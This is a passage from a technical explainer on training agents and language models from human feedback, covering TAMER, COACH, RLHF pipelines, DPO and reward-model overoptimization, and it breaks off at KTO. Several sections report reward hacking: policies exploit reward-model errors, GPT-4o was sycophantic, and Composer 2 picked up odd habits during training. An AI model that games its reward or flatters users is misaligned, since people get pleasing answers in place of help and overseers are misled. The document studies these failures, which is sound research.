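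For example, suppose the ball had raised the predicted mark for standing still to 4, and the cylinder had raised the prediction for driving forward to 2. A single +1 for standing still gives an error of −3. Because two features are present and the step size is 0.5, the prediction falls from 4 to 1, which is below the 2 for driving forward. The trainer could have avoided this drop by pressing the button as many times as before, but few people would know to do so. Under COACH, any approval strengthens the action.

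The unlearning case is convincing because it follows from TAMER's arithmetic, whoever the trainer is. The rest of the comparison is much weaker evidence, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, and the paper describes what the robot did without reporting scores. The version of COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues used on the robot also changes action preferences directly instead of following the policy's gradient, so it avoided the slow correction of near-certain choices that Najar and colleagues had criticised.

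### Learning from images

The TurtleBot's features were hand-built to pick out the colours of the two objects. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, so that people could train an agent that saw only the screen. The test was the Atari game Bowling, where each situation consisted of the last two screen images, or 51,200 numbers. A network trained from scratch would need far more marks than a person can give in a few minutes.

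Warnell and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. Before any person was involved, they trained a network to compress screen images into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. They then froze the compressing part, so the marks had to train only a small network on top of it. They also stored every mark with the actions it might refer to. Trainers gave a mark about once every 25 time steps. The program learned from each one immediately, and every 10 steps it also learned from a random batch of stored marks. Unlike the original TAMER, which splits a mark among recent actions, Deep TAMER uses the whole mark as the target for each action and varies only how much each example counts.

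Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents for 15 minutes each. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15, and six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. Nine people using the original TAMER on the same images made no progress. Other deep learning methods of the time, trained on the game's score for days, had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

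The trainers' scores came from just two games each, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. Bowling also suits this kind of training unusually well, because only a few decisions matter and anyone can see how many pins have fallen. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before pressing a button, so a delay window of up to four seconds worked better than the gamma curve from the original TAMER. The experiment still shows that people can teach an agent to do a task better than they can, provided they can recognise a good result.

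In 2019, Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH against Deep TAMER in Minecraft, using the same kind of frozen image network for both. In the first task, the character had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and both methods learned to do so reliably after a few attempts. The original COACH, which used a weighted sum, sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change it. To prevent this, Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal and always takes the most probable action, so a few marks are enough to change which action it takes.

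The second task was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned it with fewer than a hundred marks, and its trainers gave fewer marks as it improved. It occasionally forgot and cut across the middle, but nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER often stopped and sometimes got stuck turning left and right, because it partly credited marks for one turn to the opposite turn. In some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. In the first task, it had also needed many marks before its behaviour changed.

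These results match the forgetting seen on the TurtleBot, but they share its main weakness. Both trainers had again co-written the paper, and they ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second. Arumugam and colleagues left a comparison with ordinary users for later work.

### Newer work with robots

Recent robot studies have looked more at the marks themselves than at that comparison. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether people rate a cute robot more favorably. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The robot had either a plain face or a cute one with large, low-set eyes. Each person saw four runs with each face, two of which were failures. People still averaged 1.71 positive marks for every negative one with the plain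 face and 2.65 with the cute one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and the robot wasn't learning from the marks.

Generous marks are a problem for TAMER because the agent may keep preferring an action that was praised when first tried over better actions it has never tried. Eggers and colleagues tested a version that turns some approvals into disapprovals when a user seems too lenient. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the marks were positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better but stayed below zero for all ten attempts. However, it detects leniency by comparing the marks with a reward calculated by the program, and TAMER's main attraction is that it doesn't need such a reward.

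*CueLearner* (2025) instead uses a more informative signal. The trainer picks from a few options for how an action should change, so a driving robot might get "further left" rather than a thumbs-down. This takes about as little effort as giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the trainer doesn't need to know the ideal action.

In public places, it may be hard to get any explicit feedback. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot in a Japanese shopping mall that learned what to say to shoppers while talking to them. The study compared explicit feedback with signals taken from the conversation, such as whether the robot and the shopper each spoke at least twice. The program can compute this signal for every conversation, even if the shopper presses nothing. But a shopper may speak a second time because the robot was confusing.

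### When the trainer leaves

A policy trained by the direct loop keeps working after the trainer leaves, but it stops learning because there are no more marks. A learned predictor lets training continue by supplying marks in the trainer's place.

Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used saved predictors to help an ordinary reinforcement learner that was maximising a score computed by the program. The learner kept its own estimate Q(s, a) of how much future score each action would bring. Two ways of using the predictions worked best. The first chose the action with the highest value of

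Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)

without changing how the program learned Q. The second took the action with the highest predicted mark with probability β and otherwise let the learner decide. In both, β shrank over time. On Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, both methods beat TAMER alone and the ordinary learner alone. Adding the predictions to the score itself, which researchers had most often suggested, made no significant difference on the pole task. Predicted approval was therefore more useful as advice about what to try than as something to maximise.

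*GUIDE*, the system in which fifty people rated game agents with a mouse, also trained a predictor of each person's ratings during the session. Zhang and colleagues then used its predictions in place of the person's ratings for another ten minutes. Ji and Chen used the same ratings to train agents for up to 50 minutes after the person had left. They had each person's reward model vote on which of two pieces of behaviour was better, and trained a new model on the share of votes. In both maze games, agents trained on this model did better than agents trained on rewards designed by experts. Voting also worked better in those games than training one model on everyone's pooled data, which mixed contradictory ratings of similar behaviour. Voting makes sense when everyone wants the same thing, such as finding the treasure, but if an assistant's users disagree about whether it should ask questions,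 voting would replace each person's preference with the majority's.

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both reuse stored marks, but Deep COACH has to correct for changes in the policy since the trainer gave them. Deep TAMER's predictor doesn't need this correction, because an old mark still shows what the trainer thinks of that action unless the trainer's opinion has changed.

Trainers' standards change, and a predictor then learns from outdated examples. Suppose a user scored guesses +0.6 when the assistant mostly refused to help, and scored questions +1.4. Once the assistant always asks, the user's score for asking drops to +0.2. The prediction for asking falls towards 0.2, while the prediction for guessing stays at 0.6 because the assistant no longer guesses and so gets no new scores for it. Once the prediction for asking falls below 0.6, the assistant goes back to guessing. If the user is still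 giving feedback, a few disapprovals will correct it.

Knox and Stone recognized this problem in 2008. They described people's marks as a moving target and recommended learning methods that give recent marks more weight. Deep TAMER instead stores every mark and samples from them at random, so a mark from the first minute counts as much as one from the last.

After the trainer leaves, nothing corrects the predictor. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that mistakes can then accumulate, using an example with two actions in which the correct one switches once, at a random moment. An agent that gets no feedback after acting can't tell when the switch happens. Over 100 rounds, its best strategy is to change actions about halfway through, which leads to about 25 mistakes on average, and that number grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that corrects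 itself after its first error makes about one mistake per switch, however many rounds there are. With only two actions, a single thumbs-down is enough to identify the right one. Occasional feedback after training could therefore prevent most of these mistakes, provided that users still press the button when the assistant is wrong.

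## What a practical RLHF pipeline adds

Unlike TAMER, the pipelines that train language models use predicted approval as the reward for a policy-gradient method similar to the one in the direct loop. They also add several parts to the predictor and the policy, each of which prevents a failure that would occur if a company trained a large language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

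The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, and later pipelines keep much of the same order of steps.

### A starting policy worth judging

The direct loop can only strengthen what the policy already does. An untrained network that picked at random from 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would produce a given ten-token question about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so users would see only gibberish and have nothing to approve.

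Pretraining solves most of this by teaching the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. But a pretrained model continues text instead of answering it. After "Book a table for Friday" it might write "Buy flowers", because the line looks like part of a to-do list. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers that people have written. OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. For the first version, the contractors also had to write the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

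Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline for training a software engineering model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters. It gave the model more pretraining on code and a short supervised stage before any reinforcement learning. In a test on a smaller model, the copies that predicted code better after these stages also earned more reward after identical reinforcement learning.

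### Comparisons in place of marks

A thumbs-up depends on the judge's standards as well as on the answer. Suppose Ann approves of nearly everything and Ben of almost nothing. If Ann happens to see mostly guesses and Ben mostly clarifying questions, guesses collect more approval even though both judges prefer questions. Showing each of them a guess and a question side by side removes the problem. If Ann's generosity adds a constant c to her opinion of every answer, her choice depends on

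(r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂

and c cancels. Ben's strictness cancels in the same way, and so does any gradual change in either judge's standards, as long as they see both answers together. Only general leniency disappears, though. If Ann is generous to long answers in particular, she will also favour them in comparisons.

Most pipelines turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and predicts how often people will prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂:

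P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the softmax function with two options. Equal scores predict an even split. A score gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

For every recorded choice, the training program calculates

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

and adjusts the scores to reduce it. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Each choice pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, by an amount proportional to how unexpected the choice was: 0.27 for the expected choice here and 0.73 for the surprising one. If people really do prefer the first answer 73% of the time, the two kinds of push balance exactly at a gap of 1.

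Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent. In simulated robot tasks, a network that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from exact numerical scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. In Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the scores to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither was consistently better.

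OpenAI saved its contractors time by having them rank between four and nine answers for each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

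Even with comparisons, the pooled preferences of many judges can be circular, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Suppose one judge ranks asking first, then guessing, then declining. A second ranks guessing first, then declining, then asking, and a third ranks declining first, then asking, then guessing. Two out of three then prefer asking to guessing, guessing to declining, and declining to asking. No set of scores fits these majority preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model would rate all three answers equally.

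### Scores for answers nobody has judged

A reward model can apply what it learned from one judgement to any number of new answers. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the supervised model by replacing the last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted them to make the answers the contractors wrote average 0.

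To test whether the reward model had just memorised particular people's tastes, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and repeatedly trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a new person's choices almost as well as another person would.

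A reward model also goes out of date as the policy starts producing outputs that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept sending people new clips during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. OpenAI's pipeline allowed for repeated rounds of comparison and training, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used outputs from the supervised models.

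### A penalty for drifting

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed reference policy, usually the supervised model. With the penalty, training maximises

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. Every time the policy gives an answer that it has made twice as probable as the reference policy does, it pays 0.69β. The best possible policy under this objective is

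π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It keeps the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

If the booking assistant gets a reward of 1 for asking and 0 for anything else, and β = 1, the factor for asking is e, or 2.72. The weight of asking rises from 0.2 to 0.54, while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.34, gives the second row below.

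| Penalty strength | A: answer | B: ask | C: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training stops at these values because the reward minus the penalty is then the same for every action. With β = 1, asking has a reward of 1 and a penalty of log(0.40 / 0.20), which leaves about 0.30. Guessing has a reward of 0, but it is now less probable than under the reference policy, so its penalty is negative and the result is also about 0.30. The direct loop has no such stopping point, so the probability of asking keeps rising towards 1. The penalty also preserves the odds between actions with equal rewards, so guessing stays seven times as likely as declining for any positive β.

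Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, even with the penalty, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which greatly reduced these drops in performance without making contractors like the answers less.

Lambert notes that many pipelines for training models to reason have turned off the KL penalty, while Cursor kept a form of it. The penalty is mainly meant to protect against a reward model's mistakes, so it matters less when a program can check the answers.

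### Why one answer counts as one action

A person or a reward model usually judges a finished answer. InstructGPT's training therefore treated the whole answer as one action: the program drew a prompt at random, the policy answered, the reward model scored the answer, and the episode ended. The policy had actually made hundreds of choices, one for each token, but the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

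log π(y | x) = log π(token 1 | x) + log π(token 2 | x, token 1) + …

The direct loop's update works on this sum without any change. One approval pushes up every token in the answer.

Dividing the credit more finely would need information that the judgement doesn't contain. There is also no good reason to discount. With γ = 0.99 and a reward at the end, the first token of a 500-token answer would get less than 1% of the credit, though the opening sentence matters as much as the last one. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF pipelines set γ to 1. This is safe here because each episode ends after one answer, although it was disastrous for Knox and Stone's simulated cars. The next prompt is drawn at random, so the policy can't get more reward by going in circles or by influencing what the user asks next.

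The drawback is that approving a good answer also strengthens any false sentence in it, and the pipeline relies on many other answers to correct this. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Composer 2 can make hundreds of tool calls while working on a program, and when it fills its context window, it writes a summary and continues from it. Cursor gives the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so good results strengthen the summaries that led to them. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for such agents, whose steps are separate decisions with their own consequences.

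### Baselines, clipping and large batches

A direct loop updates the policy after every thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a single careless user can change it noticeably. An RLHF pipeline averages the updates from a large batch of answers before changing the policy. Averaging 400 independent updates reduces the random noise to a twentieth of that in a single update.

They also use better baselines than a running average of past rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, is an actor-critic method. Its critic makes a new prediction of the reward at each token, so different tokens in an answer can receive different credit. The critic is usually another large language model, so PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

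PPO's other feature limits how far the policy can move on the strength of one batch. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20. Once its probability passes 0.24, the expression stops increasing and this token no longer affects the update. With a negative advantage, the limit is 0.16. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when ρ is exactly 1. It matters because programs often take several steps on the same batch to get more out of it.

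Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The baseline is the group's own average, so a difficult prompt doesn't give every answer a negative advantage.

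Dividing by the standard deviation makes the policy learn as much from a trivial difference in scores as from a large one. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, for example, produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. It also dropped GRPO's division by answer length, which spreads the reward or penalty for a long answer over more tokens. With that division, a bad answer of 1,000 tokens would get a tenth of the penalty per token that a bad answer of 100 tokens gets.

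The earlier experiment with approvals alone suggests that reinforcement learning can narrow a policy to solutions it already prefers. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, the model's average result and its best result from several attempts both improved throughout training, so Cursor saw no trade-off between them.

### Several rewards and a check before release

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines everything the user liked or disliked. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions OpenAI uses to define rewards for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers then combine the rewards as a weighted sum, and the weights can determine which behaviour gets the higher total. Suppose asking a clarifying question scores 0.5 higher than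 guessing for helpfulness, but guessing scores 1 higher for user approval. With weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for approval, asking comes out ahead by 0.1. If the approval weight is 0.6 instead, guessing comes out ahead by 0.1.

Cursor rewards code that works, and adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalises annoying habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Cursor added some of these extra rewards after the model behaved unexpectedly during training. It began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it ignored every tool except the command line. Another penalty increases with effort, steeply at first and then more slowly, so an unnecessary step is penalised more on an easy task than on a long one.

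In the direct loop, each mark immediately changes the policy for the next user, so developers have no chance to check the result first. A pipeline produces a fixed candidate that they can test. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training, and with contractors who hadn't supplied training comparisons. Cursor built a benchmark from its own engineers' work because it found that public benchmarks were poor predictors of real usefulness. A typical task in Cursor's benchmark requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public ones.

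OpenAI checks candidate models with automatic tests, safety tests, conversations with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o got through these checks but flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Some of the experts had felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy and the users in the trial liked the new model. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had also added to the training rewards for this update, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting the flattery.

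| Stage of the pipeline | What the direct loop does instead | What can go wrong without the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Starts from any policy | Good answers never appear, so nobody can approve them |
| Comparisons | Uses each judge's absolute marks | Generous judges make some answers look better than they are |
| Reward model | Needs a person for every update | Training can go no faster than people can judge |
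| KL penalty | Follows the reward without limit | The policy becomes certain of one answer, or loses other abilities |
| Baselines, clipping and large batches | Makes one update per mark | Chance and careless marks move the policy too far |
| Several rewards | Uses one number for everything | A popular habit can outweigh accuracy or safety |
| Tests before release | Changes the live policy at once | Users are the first to meet every mistake |

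### How much human work the reward model saves

Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a reward model cut the feedback their agents needed by a factor of about 1,000. People took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. After 700 comparisons, which took less than an hour, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

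InstructGPT needed far more data because its prompts ranged from brainstorming to summarising. Contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, which gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage then used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the supervised model 73% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

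*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, trained its reward model on 82,000 comparisons. About 46,000 came from two public collections of human judgements, with ties removed from one. The developers generated more by computer, for instance by having a strong model answer a slightly different prompt, which produces a fluent but off-topic answer to use as the rejected response.

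Suppose that reinforcement learning takes 5,000 batches of 1,000 answers. If a person spent 30 seconds marking each answer, the direct loop would take about 42,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work. At a minute each, 46,000 comparisons take about 770 hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 for each human comparison and suggests that a language model can judge for a tenth of the price. At the human rate, the 46,000 comparisons would cost roughly $90,000 to $230,000.

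These savings matter most to a developer who pays for judgements. Users of a popular product rate responses for free, so a reward model saves the company little money, although it lets training continue without waiting for their ratings. Some tasks need neither human ratings nor a reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model, because a program could check the answer to every prompt. The developers were also concerned that errors in a reward model would outweigh the useful part of the update.

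### Whether two stages are better than one

Once people have made comparisons, a developer could train the policy on them directly. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains how direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this, by using the formula for the best KL-penalised policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. In theory, the direct route looks better, because all of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons. Training a reward model on them can lose some of that information but can't add any. Having the policy write new answers for the reward model to score doesn't add human judgements either.

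Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the two routes produce the same policy. The proof mainly assumes that reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of preferences, but also that training finds the best solution each time. In their experiment, which came close to these conditions, the routes gave different results.

The task was summarising online posts. Both routes started from the same supervised model, used the same human comparisons and trained the policy with DPO. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o compared the results with reference summaries, and the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction. A reward model could also improve a policy already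 trained directly on the same comparisons.

Both versions had the same penalty for drifting, so the penalty doesn't explain the gap between them. Training the one-stage version for twice as long didn't close the gap either. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage hardly helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more examples.

Swamy and colleagues argue that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer comparisons to learn a decent reward model than to learn a decent policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that do well under some simple reward, instead of every possible policy. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries just as well as one the same size as the policy.

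If this explanation is right, the second stage should stop helping when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. First they asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the two-stage advantage shrank to about one point at most. Then they replaced human-style judgements with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated summary, and the advantage disappeared. To predict that score, a reward model would more or less have to know the reference summary, and a policy that knew it could write it out.

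The two tests make this the best available explanation, but the experiments used fairly small models on one kind of task, with another language model as the judge. They also don't show that a pipeline would beat the direct loop if people marked every new answer, because those marks would give the policy new information that it never received in the one-stage experiments. The case for a reward model would then depend on how much the extra marks cost and whether people can mark fast enough.

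### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model's mistakes matter more as the policy gets better at exploiting them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, making 100,000 comparisons and providing the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, then trained policies to raise the smaller models' scores. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

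They used two ways of raising the score. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the policy. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the true gain closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(u − vd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(u − v log d)

The constants u and v depend on the reward model. Roughly, u measures how much the first steps help, and v measures how quickly errors accumulate. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = u / 2v and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

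One likely cause is that a pattern in the answers people compared doesn't hold for other answers. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model will favour length, and the policy can keep adding text long after this stops improving the answer. Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one.

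The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It made the policy stop earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer could do as well by stopping training at the right moment, though the penalty would still be a convenient way to do so.

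Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train the policy directly on comparisons follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for their bias toward long answers didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, where true rewards follow a bell curve, the gain can't exceed

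σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller term limits the gain. If K is smaller, the policy misses some possible improvement, and if it is larger, the policy starts to exploit errors. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies increasing K by only about 0.7.

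They tested how the formula depends on the amount of data by using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted clearly worse. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were wrong. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and left tests with human judges and real policy training for later.

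New comparisons of the policy's latest answers may help more than a larger set of old ones. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times over the same total distance, the true gain increases by vd log k. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short, so it can't be extended to the direct loop, where people in effect update their judgement after every answer. The direct loop avoids this kind of error because it has no reward model to go out of date. But a policy can also learn to win people's approval without helping them, and Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't measure that because the gold model's score was correct by definition.

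## Language models trained on thumbs without a reward model

A language model can also learn directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, without a reward model. The main difficulty is that the model generates a reply one token at a time, while the user gives the whole reply a single rating.

### One mark on a sentence with one mistake

Suppose a user books a table for Friday and the assistant confirms it with "Your table is ready for Saturday". Treat each word as one token. The log-probability of the reply is the sum of six log-probabilities, and the mark multiplies the slope of every one of them. At step size 1, the preference for each chosen word changes by the mark times 1 minus the word's probability:

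| Word | Probability | Change after thumbs-up | Change after thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| table | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| is | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| ready | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| for | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Saturday | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.80 |

A user who skims the reply and presses thumbs-up strengthens the wrong word, "Saturday", most, because it was the least expected. If "Friday" had a probability of 0.75, the thumbs-up raises "Saturday" from 0.20 to 0.53 and lowers "Friday" to 0.42. A thumbs-down works well on this word, cutting "Saturday" to 0.05 and raising "Friday" to 0.92, but it also lowers the probabilities of "Your" and "ready", which were fine.

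The policy needs many ratings to separate the good words from the bad. Replies that say "Friday" and replies that say "Saturday" share their first five words, so approvals and disapprovals partly cancel on those words, while the day gets a consistent signal. Learning takes a long time when there are many possible replies. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculated that there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sentences with a vocabulary of 50,000, and the learner gets a rating for one of them.

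### Translation systems that learned from ratings

Researchers in machine translation studied this problem before chatbots became popular. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) trained a system using only a score for the one translation it had produced, without giving it a correct translation. A program calculated the scores from human translations withheld from the system.

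Nguyen and colleagues made such scores more like human ratings by rounding them to a few levels, adding random variation and simulating harsh or generous raters. In the real ratings they used as a guide, a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person. Their actor-critic system still improved with realistic levels of noise.

Ratings from real customers proved harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained a translation system on 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. They measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. The system scored 28.38 before training on the ratings and 28.19 after. It also scored 28.19 when trained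 on ratings shuffled at random among the titles, so it had learned nothing useful from the real ones.

Half of the titles had five stars, and the shoppers' ratings didn't correlate with those of three bilingual experts. Shoppers might have been rating the product or its photo rather than the title. Shoppers gave one title one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66.

The eBay researchers got a better signal from searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the program rewarded each word in the title that matched the search, so every word had its own score. The share of title words that matched the search rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% when the system imitated the logged titles. The word-level reward needed supervised training alongside it, because otherwise the system would have learned to output only search terms. *Correct Me If You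 Can* (2020) gets word-level feedback more explicitly, by having people mark the wrong words in a translation without having to supply the right ones.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compares learning directly from human feedback with learning through a reward model, which it calls a reward estimator. Sixteen university students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

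| How the system learned | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 27.0 |
| Directly from the ratings | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |

The direct method overfitted because it could only replay the 800 rated translations, whereas a reward model could score new ones. However, the reward models had also trained on 90,000 other translations that a program had scored by comparing them with human translations, and some of their advantage may have come from this extra data.

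The direct method also differed from a live loop, in which the system would keep producing new translations and receiving scores for them. In a simulation where every new translation received an accurate score, direct learning reached 32.5, well above any system trained on the 800 ratings. This suggests a reward model helps most when ratings are scarce.

### KTO and other methods for single labels

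The best-known method for training a language model on separate good and bad labels is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example consists of a prompt x, an answer y and a label, desirable or undesirable.

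The method first measures how much more likely the policy has become to give the answer than a fixed reference policy:

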